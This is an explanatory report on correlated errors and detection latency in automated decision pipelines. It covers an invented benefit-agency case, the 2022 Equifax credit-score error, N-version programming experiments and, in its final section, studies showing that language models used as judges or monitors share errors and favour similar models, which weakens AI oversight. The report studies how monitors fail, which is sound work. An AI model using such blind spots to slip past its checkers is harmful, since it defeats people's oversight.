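# Correlated errors and detection latency in high-volume automated decision pipelines

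## What an automated decision pipeline is and when its errors stay hidden

An automated decision pipeline is a chain of software steps that decides cases with little or no human review of each one. Benefit agencies use pipelines to set payments, brokers to send orders to stock exchanges, social media platforms to remove posts, and companies that run language models to answer requests. The largest pipelines make millions of decisions a day.

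A clerk who misreads one form will probably read the next one correctly, but a fault in a pipeline can repeat the same mistake in every similar case until someone fixes the fault. The software can run normally the whole time. Correlated errors are errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause. Detection latency is the time from the first wrong decision until someone in charge recognises the problem.

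The software can be simple. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the Australian office that investigates complaints about government agencies, applies the term "automated system" to everything from a fixed formula for a rate of payment to machine learning that makes predictions. The term also covers systems that only recommend a decision to an official, or that gather facts by matching data from other databases. A system that only recommends comes close to being an automated decision pipeline if the official approves nearly every recommendation.

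### One claim from start to finish

A pipeline has input data, a set of rules or a model, a decision, an action and a record. For example, a shop assistant who earns $300 a fortnight might apply for income support. The input is her form, plus a pay figure that her employer's payroll software sends to the agency. The rule grants $400 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of pay above $100, so the decision is a payment of 400 − 0.5 × (300 − 100) = $300. The action is a bank transfer and a letter. The record is a database entry with the inputs, the version of the rule and the result, which an official can consult if she appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends an audit trail full enough to recall each decision point. In a pipeline with a trained model, a score and a cut-off would replace the formula, and the rest would be much the same.

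Now the payroll company changes its export to send monthly pay instead of fortnightly pay. The shop assistant earns the same as before, but the agency receives a figure of $650. Its software still treats this as a fortnight's pay and grants 400 − 0.5 × (650 − 100) = $125.

The formula and the arithmetic are right. A check for missing or absurd values would accept $650 because it is an ordinary fortnight's pay. The audit trail would show an income of $650 and a payment of $125, which are consistent. The fault is in the meaning of one field, where one organisation's data enters another's system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide emphasises this point and advises agencies to settle early what terms such as "income" mean when their systems exchange data.

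### Loud failures and silent errors

If the new export had put words in the pay field instead of a number, the agency's software would probably have stopped with an error message, and claims would have piled up until a technician looked. In *Failure Atlas*, a study of the software that passes requests between applications and language models, Pandey and Singh (2026) call this kind of failure loud, meaning that standard monitoring picks it up: crashes, refused requests, error codes, and health checks that time out. They define silent failures as those that return a success code and pass every health check while the content is wrong. They argue that engineers fix loud failures because an alert prompts them to, and that silent failures last because there is no alert. Their catalogue explains how this happens, but it has only five entries, two of them silent, and does not measure how common silent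 failures are.

A silent error is a wrong decision that looks normal to the system and triggers no alert, such as the $125 payment. Dependable computing normally uses "silent" differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) calls a failure silent when the system delivers no output at all. In its terms, the $125 payment would be an unsignaled content failure, meaning that the system delivers wrong output without a warning. The paper also treats a missing warning as a failure of the detecting mechanism. On that view, a silent error usually involves two defects, one in the decision and one in whatever should have checked it.

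In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified public incidents with AI systems by how they were discovered. Of the 36 incidents with verifiable sources, 19 (53%) came to light only weeks to months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, rather than through an alert within minutes or discovery within hours or days. This share is rough because one person assembled the set from court documents, regulatory filings and published incident reports, which probably over-represent long-lasting failures, and because at least one of the scheme's six failure categories is silent by definition. Still, it suggests that silent failures are not rare.

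*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on language models. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 other automatic checks, which found no problem during most of the incidents. People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing that it looked odd. Wu acknowledges that the tests' poor results are partly a selection effect, since any failure they caught never became a silent incident. The count also excludes failures that nobody had yet noticed, so silent failures could last longer than 60 days.

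### Independent and correlated errors

Two systems that each make 50,000 decisions a day can have the same average error rate of 1% but very different patterns of errors. The first gets 1% of its decisions wrong every day, with no pattern to which ones. The second gets every decision right for 99 days and every decision wrong on the hundredth. Over the hundred days, each system makes 50,000 errors in 5 million decisions, so the average error rate does not distinguish them.

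A reviewer who picks a day at random and checks 100 decisions has about a 63% chance of finding at least one error in the system with scattered errors and a 1% chance in the system with the bad day. On the bad day, checking a single decision is enough to find an error, and every other decision made that day is also wrong. Finding a scattered error doesn't help the reviewer predict whether the next decision is wrong.

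The scattered errors are independent, while the errors of the bad day are correlated, meaning that one error makes others more likely. The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly errors are correlated, from 0 for the first system to 1 for the second. The dependability literature uses different terms for the same thing. Avižienis et al. call faults with a common cause "related faults". These generally produce similar errors, which the detection mechanism in use cannot tell apart, and the resulting failures are called "common-mode failures".

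Correlated errors can cluster in a segment as well as on a single day. A segment is a subgroup of cases with a common feature, such as form type, region or employer. Suppose the invented agency reassesses 700,000 claimants every fortnight, or 50,000 a day, and 14,000 of them work for employers with the changed payroll software. The error rate jumps to 100% in that segment but rises by only 2 percentage points across the whole pipeline, which is easy to miss on a chart of all payments.

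### The five dates of an incident

The course of any such incident has five points worth dating. The table gives them with dates for the invented agency.

| Point | Definition | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first wrong decision | Day 0: the first monthly pay figure leads to a payment of $125 |
| First available signal | The first evidence that could have revealed the error | Day 4: a claimant phones about her payment |
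| Recognition | Someone in charge accepts that it is an error | Day 290: the head of payments agrees that the pay figures are wrong |
| Halt | The wrong decisions stop | Day 300: technicians correct the import |
| Repair | The organisation corrects past decisions | Day 700: the agency pays the last of the arrears |

Detection latency is the time from an error's onset to its recognition, which was 290 days in this case. A signal counts as available if somebody could have read it, whether or not anybody did. It can be available before the onset, as when a test run produces a warning that nobody opens.

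Companies that run large computer services measure similar intervals. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, Martin Check, an engineering manager at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, divides an outage into time to detect, time to engage the right engineer and time to fix. Their sum, time to mitigate, corresponds roughly to the time from onset to halt. Check ends time to detect when the incident becomes visible to an operator, which makes sense for an outage because people accept that there is a problem almost as soon as they see it. With wrong decisions, acceptance can come months later, so detection latency in this report ends at recognition.

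### Exposure

The number of wrong decisions that a fault causes before the halt is the exposure:

exposure = volume per day × added error rate × days from onset to halt

The added error rate counts only the errors the fault causes, not those the pipeline would make anyway. With 50,000 decisions a day and an added error rate of 2%, the fault produces 1,000 wrong decisions a day. The exposure is 3,000 wrong decisions if the pipeline is halted after 3 days, and 300,000 if it is halted after 300 days. If the volume or error rate changes over time, the exposure is the sum of the errors the fault adds each day.

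The formula covers the time up to the halt, including the delay after the agency recognizes the error. In the invented case, the ten days between recognition and halt add 10,000 wrong decisions that the agency issued when it already knew about the error. The claimants' first phone call comes on day 4, so the agency can halt on day 3 only if it has its own signal of the error.

Exposure is a count of decisions, so it doesn't show how many people were affected or how badly. The 300,000 wrong decisions affect 14,000 claimants, about 21 each, and a payment that is $5 short counts the same as one that is $175 short. Claimants also stay out of pocket after the halt, until the errors are repaired. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide warns that one error in design or operation could produce a very large number of wrong decisions, which can take a great deal of time and staff to correct. It advises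 agencies to plan for this before a system goes live.

### Where the time goes

In the invented case, the 290 days of detection latency had three stages. For four days no signal existed, because the letters were still in the post. For the next 116 days the claimants' calls sat in the call log under "payment query", and nobody sorted them by employer. Then a team leader sorted them and reported the pattern, but for 170 days her superiors answered that the rule was working correctly. In another incident, one stage might take up almost all the time, and a remedy for one stage does little for the others.

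Bajaj separates two reasons an organisation may have no signal of a failure. In structural blindness, nothing in the available data could distinguish the failing system from a healthy one. In incidental blindness, a known kind of monitor would have shown the failure, but nobody had installed it. The invented agency's blindness was mostly incidental, because a daily chart of average payments by payroll supplier would have shown a sharp drop on day 0. For first-time claimants, however, the agency would have had no earlier pay figure to compare, and only outside evidence such as a payslip could have exposed the mistake.

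A monitor can report that all is well when it has checked nothing. Wu found 67 checks that had run empty code for months, so they always passed. In another incident Wu describes, the operating system blocked diagnostic tools from accessing the files they were meant to inspect. The tools returned blank results, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal.

Errors can also stay hidden when a signal exists but nobody reads it. In one incident that Wu describes, a component fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days, and nobody read the log line that recorded it. Patterns in complaints are also easy to miss, because each caller describes one payment and the common cause appears only when somebody counts the calls by segment. Relying on outsiders to raise the alarm is also slow. Check reports that on Azure, detection took ten times as long when customers found the outage as when monitoring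 did. Better monitoring might not have closed the whole gap, since the outages that monitoring misses may be harder to detect.

The last part of the delay, between reading a signal and accepting it, depends less on software. Avižienis et al. note that a system can follow its specification exactly and still fail its users because the specification is wrong, and that such failures can be disputed. The invented agency's rule fails in this way. It does what the documentation promises, so an official who asks only whether it ran correctly will be told, truthfully, that it did.

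The communication scholar Ananny (2022) argues in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* that people decide what counts as an algorithmic error, and that the decision depends on who has the power to define success. Some see a mistake where others see "just a system working as intended". He also distinguishes one-off mistakes, which an organisation can correct and forget, from those that reveal something systematic. He bases his argument on a single case of exam-monitoring software and does not measure how much delay such disputes cause. His argument does fit the 170 days in which the team leader had the evidence but lacked the authority. As long as her superiors treated each call as a separate grievance, they could correct one payment at a time and leave the import unchanged.

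## How one fault produces thousands of identical errors

A pipeline runs every case through one set of rules, one version of the code, a handful of data feeds and perhaps one trained model. A fault in any of these can cause an error in every case that depends on it. The US credit bureau Equifax had such a fault in spring 2022, and regulators and the company have since published most of its timeline.

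### The Equifax score error

Equifax collects records of people's loans and repayments, and sells credit reports and scores to lenders, who use the scores to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. To calculate a score, software first turns a person's file into attributes, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of credit applications in the past month. A scoring model then turns the attributes into a number. Many attributes depend on the current date.

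On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, which calculated attributes used by credit scoring models. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that Equifax had put "test code" on the live server, which then calculated some attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models, including FICO's, used the wrong attributes and sometimes produced wrong scores. Equifax also sold attributes directly, so scores that other companies calculated from them could be wrong as well. Equifax consented to the order without admitting its findings, but it accepts that a coding error changed some scores.

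The CFPB does not name the fixed date, so suppose the server treated every day as 1 January 2022. A woman who opened her first credit card in February 2012 applies for a car loan on 25 March 2022. Her oldest account is ten years old, but the server calculates nine, which may lower her score. If she also applied for three other loans in early March, the server misses them because they are dated after 1 January, which may raise her score. Her credit file and the scoring formula are both correct, so this is a silent error like the invented agency's $125 payment.

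One fault produced errors of different sizes, and no error in most scores. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reported figures that Equifax had sent to companies that resell its data, as relayed by an anonymous source in that industry. About 88% of the mortgage scores from the server were unaffected. Fewer than 9% changed by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* also put the affected share at about 12%, citing an alert from the mortgage agency Freddie Mac, but this is not independent confirmation because Freddie Mac got the number from Equifax. The error also reached car lenders. Senator Warren's office cited a large one that had learned of several thousand affected applicants.

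The number of people affected depends on what counts as an error. Using Equifax's own analysis, the CFPB reported that over 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 with scores at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) had earlier reported that under 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more, without giving the direction. If both counts are right, about half of these larger shifts may have been upward. The largest count comes from a class action that Equifax agreed to settle for $100 million in August 2026. The settlement covers around 4 million people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) includes anyone for whom Equifax reported a score or attribute that differed from what it would have been without the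 error. Equifax identified these people in 2022 by recalculating the scores with the fault corrected.

All of these counts are based on the company's recalculation, and some leave people out. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state, reports lowered scores for about 51,000 residents, plus an unknown number whose files companies had checked through "soft" inquiries, which do not appear on a credit report.

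The CFPB does not explain how Equifax found the error. The best evidence is in the Pennsylvania settlement, which refers to "unexpected score values" and dates the start of Equifax's investigation to 22 March, five days after the code change. It does not identify who noticed the values, which could have been an employee, a monitoring program or a lender. Equifax may also have begun investigating before it accepted that there was an error. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) reported that Equifax discovered the error in March. If so, the discovery came between 22 and 31 March, a detection latency of 5 to 14 days.

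Equifax partly fixed the fault on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April, 22 days after the onset and 17 days after the investigation began. (In 2022 the company gave 6 April as the end; it now gives 8 April.) If the 4 million people were spread evenly over the period, going back to the old code on 22 March would have kept the number to about 900,000. This estimate is rough because the number of credit checks varies from day to day, but it suggests that most of the exposure came between the first signal and the halt. In the invented benefit agency, by contrast, 290 days passed before recognition and ten after it.

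Repairing the damage took far longer than correcting the code. Lenders first heard of the problem around 20 May, six weeks after the halt, according to the source who spoke to National Mortgage Professional. By then some had closed loans at prices based on the wrong scores. On 17 August, Crabtree (2022), the head of Equifax's mortgage business, was still asking lenders for their own analyses of who had lost out. Dozens of lenders and insurers compensated customers and claimed the money back from Equifax, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reported that the court gave the class settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, more than four years after Equifax had corrected the code.

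### Six kinds of shared fault

The Equifax error occurred because the company deployed the wrong code. Other shared parts of a pipeline can also fail, and which cases come out wrong depends on which part fails.

| Source of the fault | Cases that come out wrong | What people can see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule or specification | All cases under the rule, from its first day | Decisions that match the documentation |
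| Coding or deployment defect | Cases that reach the faulty code, from its release | Sometimes a jump at the release, otherwise plausible results |
| Missing, stale or misread input | Cases that depend on one feed or field | A shift at one supplier, region or date |
| Blind spot in a trained model | Cases that look alike to the model | Confident scores, with no faulty line of code to find |
| Shared threshold or reference list | Cases near the cut-off or matching a wrong entry | Ordinary refusals or matches |
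| Feedback | Later cases that reuse an earlier wrong output | Records that appear to confirm one another |

A wrong rule is hard for an organisation to notice because its software, tests and manual are all based on it. In Australia, a rule that averaged annual income over fortnights raised false welfare debts. The CFPB found a smaller example at Equifax, which handles roughly 765,000 requests a month from people who want their credit files corrected. Its policy generally required supporting documents to include the full account number, so every otherwise reliable document with only a partial number failed, however carefully staff followed the policy.

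Errors caused by a coding defect can remain in records after the code is fixed. In March 2022, the month of the score error, Equifax made a second coding mistake that duplicated disputed debt-collection records in 46,400 files. It corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the clean-up, staff found 10,000 more duplicates from a fault dating back to January 2020 or earlier, and traced further duplicates to three other systems. The older fault had gone unnoticed for over two years, and staff found it only because the larger one made them look for duplicates.

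Input faults differ in how fast they grow. A misread field, such as the monthly pay that the invented agency read as fortnightly, produces its full error on the first day. So does a missing value if the software replaces blanks with zero, because every employee of the supplier that left the field blank appears to have no income. A stale value is almost right at first but becomes less accurate over time. If a table of exchange rates stops updating, conversions may be off by a fraction of a percent on the first day and by 5% six months later. Because the error grows gradually, a monitor that compares each day with the day before may never detect it. Equifax's fixed date would have produced the same kind of gradual error if it was close to the release.

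A model acquires blind spots from its training data. Suppose an agency trains a fraud model on past claims, and the few claimants in the data with three employers at once were nearly all fraudulent. The model learns to treat three employers as a sign of fraud. When a fruit-growing region joins the scheme, with thousands of honest seasonal workers who pick for several farms, the model flags almost all of them. Nobody wrote this rule, so staff cannot find it in a manual or review it before launch. It can also be hard to determine which cases are affected, because the combination of features they share may not match any field in the agency's reports. Different models can share errors too. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found this in models trained on the same housing data.

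When a lender uses a cutoff, a small error in a score changes the decision only for people near the cutoff. If a lender refuses everyone below 620, a score that is 10 points too low changes the decision only for applicants whose true score is between 620 and 629. This supports Equifax's claim that only a small number of people with a changed score may have received a different credit decision. The claim is weaker for interest rates, which many lenders set in bands. If bands are 20 points wide and scores are spread evenly, a 10-point drop moves half of the applicants into a worse band. The CFPB concluded only that thousands of people may have had worse terms, and nobody has published a count of wrong lending decisions.

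A wrong entry in a reference list affects everything that matches it, as when a platform adds a harmless picture to its list of banned images. A wrong entry in a table of standard phrases would have the same effect. In 2020 Equifax discovered that its letters had described about 50,000 people's bankruptcies as "discharged" when they should have been "dismissed". A dismissal, unlike a discharge, ends the case without releasing the debtor from debts. The CFPB gives no cause, but the same wrong word in so many letters would be consistent with a faulty link between a code and its text.

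Feedback makes errors depend on earlier errors. Under Equifax's policy, if someone disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days, the company presumed the later disputes frivolous unless they contained new information. Equifax could therefore presume a third dispute frivolous even when the first two had failed because of its own mistake. The CFPB found that the company had no adequate procedure for checking whether its earlier handling had caused the repeat dispute. Equifax also sometimes deleted a wrong item without recording the deletion, so the item could return if the lender or debt collector sent it again.

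These categories overlap. A coding defect on an Equifax server affected the scoring models as stale input would, and lenders' thresholds then determined which people it harmed. For detection, the important question is usually which cases passed through the faulty part, because the answer shows the organisation where to look for more errors and which decisions it must repair.

### Human decision-makers

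People misread forms, get tired and weigh the same facts differently, so their errors often differ. A hundred loan officers would not all start counting from the wrong date on the same morning. Researchers can measure how much decision-makers differ in US federal courts, because judges in the same courthouse receive comparable mixes of cases. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated that two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in the average sentence they gave in 1986–87.

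National sentencing guidelines took effect in late 1987. In 1988–93 the expected difference was about 11%, or 3.9 months. Congress also introduced new mandatory minimum sentences then, so the guidelines may not explain the whole change. Either way, common instructions seem to have made the judges' decisions more alike, though differences remained.

The study measures disagreement rather than error, because nobody knows the correct sentence, but it suggests how shared instructions affect mistakes. Correct instructions prevent many individual errors, but when the instructions are wrong, everyone who follows them makes the same error, and there is less of the disagreement that might have exposed it. Errors in an office with a detailed manual and joint training are therefore more correlated than those of a hundred independent judges, but less than those of a single program.

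Human officers differ from an automated pipeline in two ways, even when their manual is wrong. Some officers will misunderstand the manual, or ignore it because the result looks absurd, and their decisions will then conflict with their colleagues'. Officers also work more slowly. An officer who decides 40 cases a day, all wrongly, needs 250 working days to make 10,000 wrong decisions, while the invented agency's pipeline issued that many in ten days.

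### What correlation does to the error count

Let n be the number of decisions in a pipeline, p the chance that any one of them is wrong, and ρ the error correlation between any two of them. The expected number of errors is np whatever the correlation, but correlation changes how far the actual number is likely to be from np.

To calculate the variance, the usual measure of spread, count each wrong decision as 1 and each right one as 0. A single decision then has a variance of p(1 − p), and n decisions contribute np(1 − p). If the decisions are independent, that is the total. If they are correlated, every pair adds a covariance, a term that measures how far the two go wrong together. It equals ρp(1 − p). There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the total is:

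variance of the error count = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The variance of the number of errors in n decisions is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two decisions. The part without ρ grows with n and the part with ρ grows with nearly n², so even a small correlation dominates when the volume is high. For example, a pipeline that makes 10,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 1% averages 100 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the variance is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 and the standard deviation is about 10, so most days have between 80 and 120 errors. If ρ = 0.01, the bracket is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 101. The variance rises to about 10,000 and the standard deviation to about 100, as large as the mean.

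If 1% of decisions are wrong, a correlation of 0.01 between errors means that when one decision is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises to about 2%. That increase would be hard to notice by comparing a few pairs of cases. In a small office that makes 50 decisions a day, the same correlation would multiply the variance of the daily error count by only about 1.5.

Two pipelines can have the same average error rate and the same correlation but very different patterns of errors. Suppose both average 1% with ρ = 0.01. In the first, the error rate is 0.9% on 99 days out of 100 and 10.9% on the hundredth. At 10,000 decisions a day, that is about 90 errors on a normal day and 1,090 on the bad one. In the second, the error rate is close to zero on half of the days and close to 2% on the rest. The problem in the second pipeline becomes visible within a week, while the first can look excellent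 for months. An organisation that had never seen a bad day in the first pipeline would underestimate both its average error rate and its correlation.

The same bracket gives the effective number, that is, how many independent decisions would carry as much information about the underlying error rate:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective number for the 10,000 decisions is 10,000 / 101, or about 99. Adding more decisions barely raises this number because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here. Even a million decisions under the same conditions would have an effective number of about 100. Ten thousand decisions from one day therefore provide much more information about that day than about the conditions the pipeline will meet next month.

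Both formulas assume that every pair of decisions is equally correlated, but real errors usually cluster. Suppose the 10,000 decisions concern 100 employers with 100 workers each, and errors are correlated only among workers of the same employer. The bracket then uses the cluster size, 100, instead of the total. With ρ = 0.01 within each employer, the standard deviation is only about 14. But if each employer's payroll data are either entirely right or entirely wrong, ρ is 1, the bracket equals 100, and the standard deviation is again about 100. The 10,000 decisions are then equivalent to exactly 100 independent ones, one for each employer.

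### A wrong segment inside an acceptable average

In that last case, an error rate of 1% means that on average one employer in a hundred has every payment wrong and the other 99 have none wrong. The figure is correct for the pipeline as a whole, but no worker in it faces that rate.

The overall error rate is the average of the segments' error rates, weighted by segment size. A pipeline that makes a million decisions a month might have a normal error rate of 1% and an alarm set at 2%. If every decision in a segment of 10,000 cases is wrong, the other 990,000 cases still produce 9,900 errors. The total is then 19,900 errors, or 1.99%, so the segment can fail for years without triggering the alarm.

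A failing segment may not raise the average error rate. Suppose an update to the same pipeline reduces ordinary errors from 1% to 0.6% but causes errors in all 4,000 cases of one segment. The total falls from 10,000 errors to about 9,980. Someone who compares the two versions by their average will see a tiny improvement and approve the update.

Average outputs can also hide errors, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If half of a group's credit scores rise by 25 points and the other half fall by 25, the average stays the same. Equifax's figures suggest that something like this happened with the larger shifts, so a daily chart of the average score might have shown little. Comparing each new score with the one the old code would have given for the same file would have shown every change. Equifax made essentially this comparison in 2022, after the error, to find the people affected.

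Calculating the error rate separately for each segment can reveal the fault when someone has guessed the right segments. A case record with 30 fields, each with ten possible values, has 300 segments defined by a single value and 43,500 defined by a pair of values. Most contain few cases, and some will have a high error rate on any given day by chance. Once analysts know which part of the pipeline is faulty, they can narrow the choice, for example by supplier for an import fault or by software version for a code change, but before then they have thousands of possible segments to check.

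## Why a second checker often misses the same errors

An organisation can try to catch silent errors by having a second system decide the same cases and sending every disagreement to a person. In the invented benefit agency, a second program could recalculate each payment. But it would receive the shop assistant's pay as $650, just as the first program did, and would also grant $125. The two programs would agree on all 1,000 wrong payments a day, so nobody would have a reason to look at them.

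False agreement occurs when two checkers accept the same wrong answer, so no disagreement flags the error. A second checker can expose an error only if it gets that case right, so its value depends on how often both checkers are wrong on the same case. In the 1980s, engineers studied how often separately written programs failed together, and much of what they found also holds for language models.

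### Programs written separately

N-version programming is a way to protect critical software from its own faults. Several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority answer counts as correct. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

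Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs for an input differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

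Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Every shared fault in the researchers' preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so the faults probably didn't come from students learning the same habits from the same teachers.

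About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, the program had to test whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student overlooked one of the arrangements in which they do. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood the geometry. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

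The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson replied that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others, but they limited their conclusion to the one problem the programs were written to solve. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the same faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the shared failures.

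Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs by independent authors can fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that such authors might write that would fail on input x. If two authors work independently, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on an input drawn at random is the average of θ² over all inputs, and by the definition of variance:

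average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the rate that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, independently written programs fail together more often than that. Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. On average, a program then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence predicts that two programs fail together on one in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

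This result is an average over all pairs of programs that might have been written. Two particular programs can still fail on entirely different inputs, as some pairs in the student experiment did.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how variation in input difficulty affects a majority vote. They assumed that about 99% of inputs caused no failures and that none caused more than 10% of programs to fail. Under these assumptions, reducing the system's failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with the five predicted by the independence model. They had no measurements of real difficulty, so the 17 is an illustration. Adding versions can also make the system less reliable on some inputs. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among many programs will almost certainly be wrong, while a single program has a 40% chance of being right.

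Engineers had already found common faults in redundant systems. But the idea researchers now apply to AI, that separately built checkers can fail together because the same cases are hard for all of them, comes from this model and the student experiment.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test software. They combined five such systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million inputs, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake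 was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

### How large the false agreement is

Consider a pipeline and a checker that both answer yes or no, for example on whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. If both are wrong about a case, they gave the same wrong answer. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of the pipeline and the checker. Let E₁ equal 1 when the pipeline is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ the same way for the checker. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement.

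The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is this average minus p₁p₂. The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √[p₁(1 − p₁)] and √[p₂(1 − p₂)]. Solving for the average gives:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)]√[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the rate at which both checkers would be wrong by chance, and the second is the extra rate due to correlation between their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two language models that judge the same claims, and illustrates it with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, the rate of false agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. With ρ = 0.3, it is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218 ≈ 2.5%. It cannot exceed 5%, because both checkers cannot be wrong more often than the better one is, so ρ is at most about 0.69 in this example.

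The table applies these figures to a pipeline that makes 50,000 decisions a day and gets 5% of them wrong, with a checker that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Pipeline errors the checker misses each day | Pipeline errors it exposes | Disagreements for staff to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 250 | 2,250 | 7,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 1,230 | 1,270 | 5,040 |
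| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the checker misses about five times as many errors as it would if the two systems' errors were independent. The last column is easy to misread because the systems disagree less often as their errors become more correlated, which leaves staff less to examine. A manager who sees disagreements fall after a software update might conclude that the pipeline has improved, when the checker has only started to make the same mistakes as the first system.

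### Language models as checkers

Many companies now use one language model to grade or filter the output of another, often because there is too much output for people to read. This could work well if models from different companies made unrelated mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. After allowing for such features, more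 accurate models still had more similar errors.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often both models are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the effect, because two models that both gave the right answer would then appear to share an error.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge, without seeing the official solutions, whether 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen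 model 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes had become more alike as the models became more capable.

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.18 independent ones. Judges six to nine together added only 0.22 of an effective vote.

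The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs and its best member on 71.8%, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or combining them with an established statistical method for unreliable raters, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Human readers also disagree on many of the pairs, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

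*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges on choosing the better of two responses. The judges were five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each used with two styles of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers barely affected the correlation, so random mistakes in those answers are unlikely to explain it.

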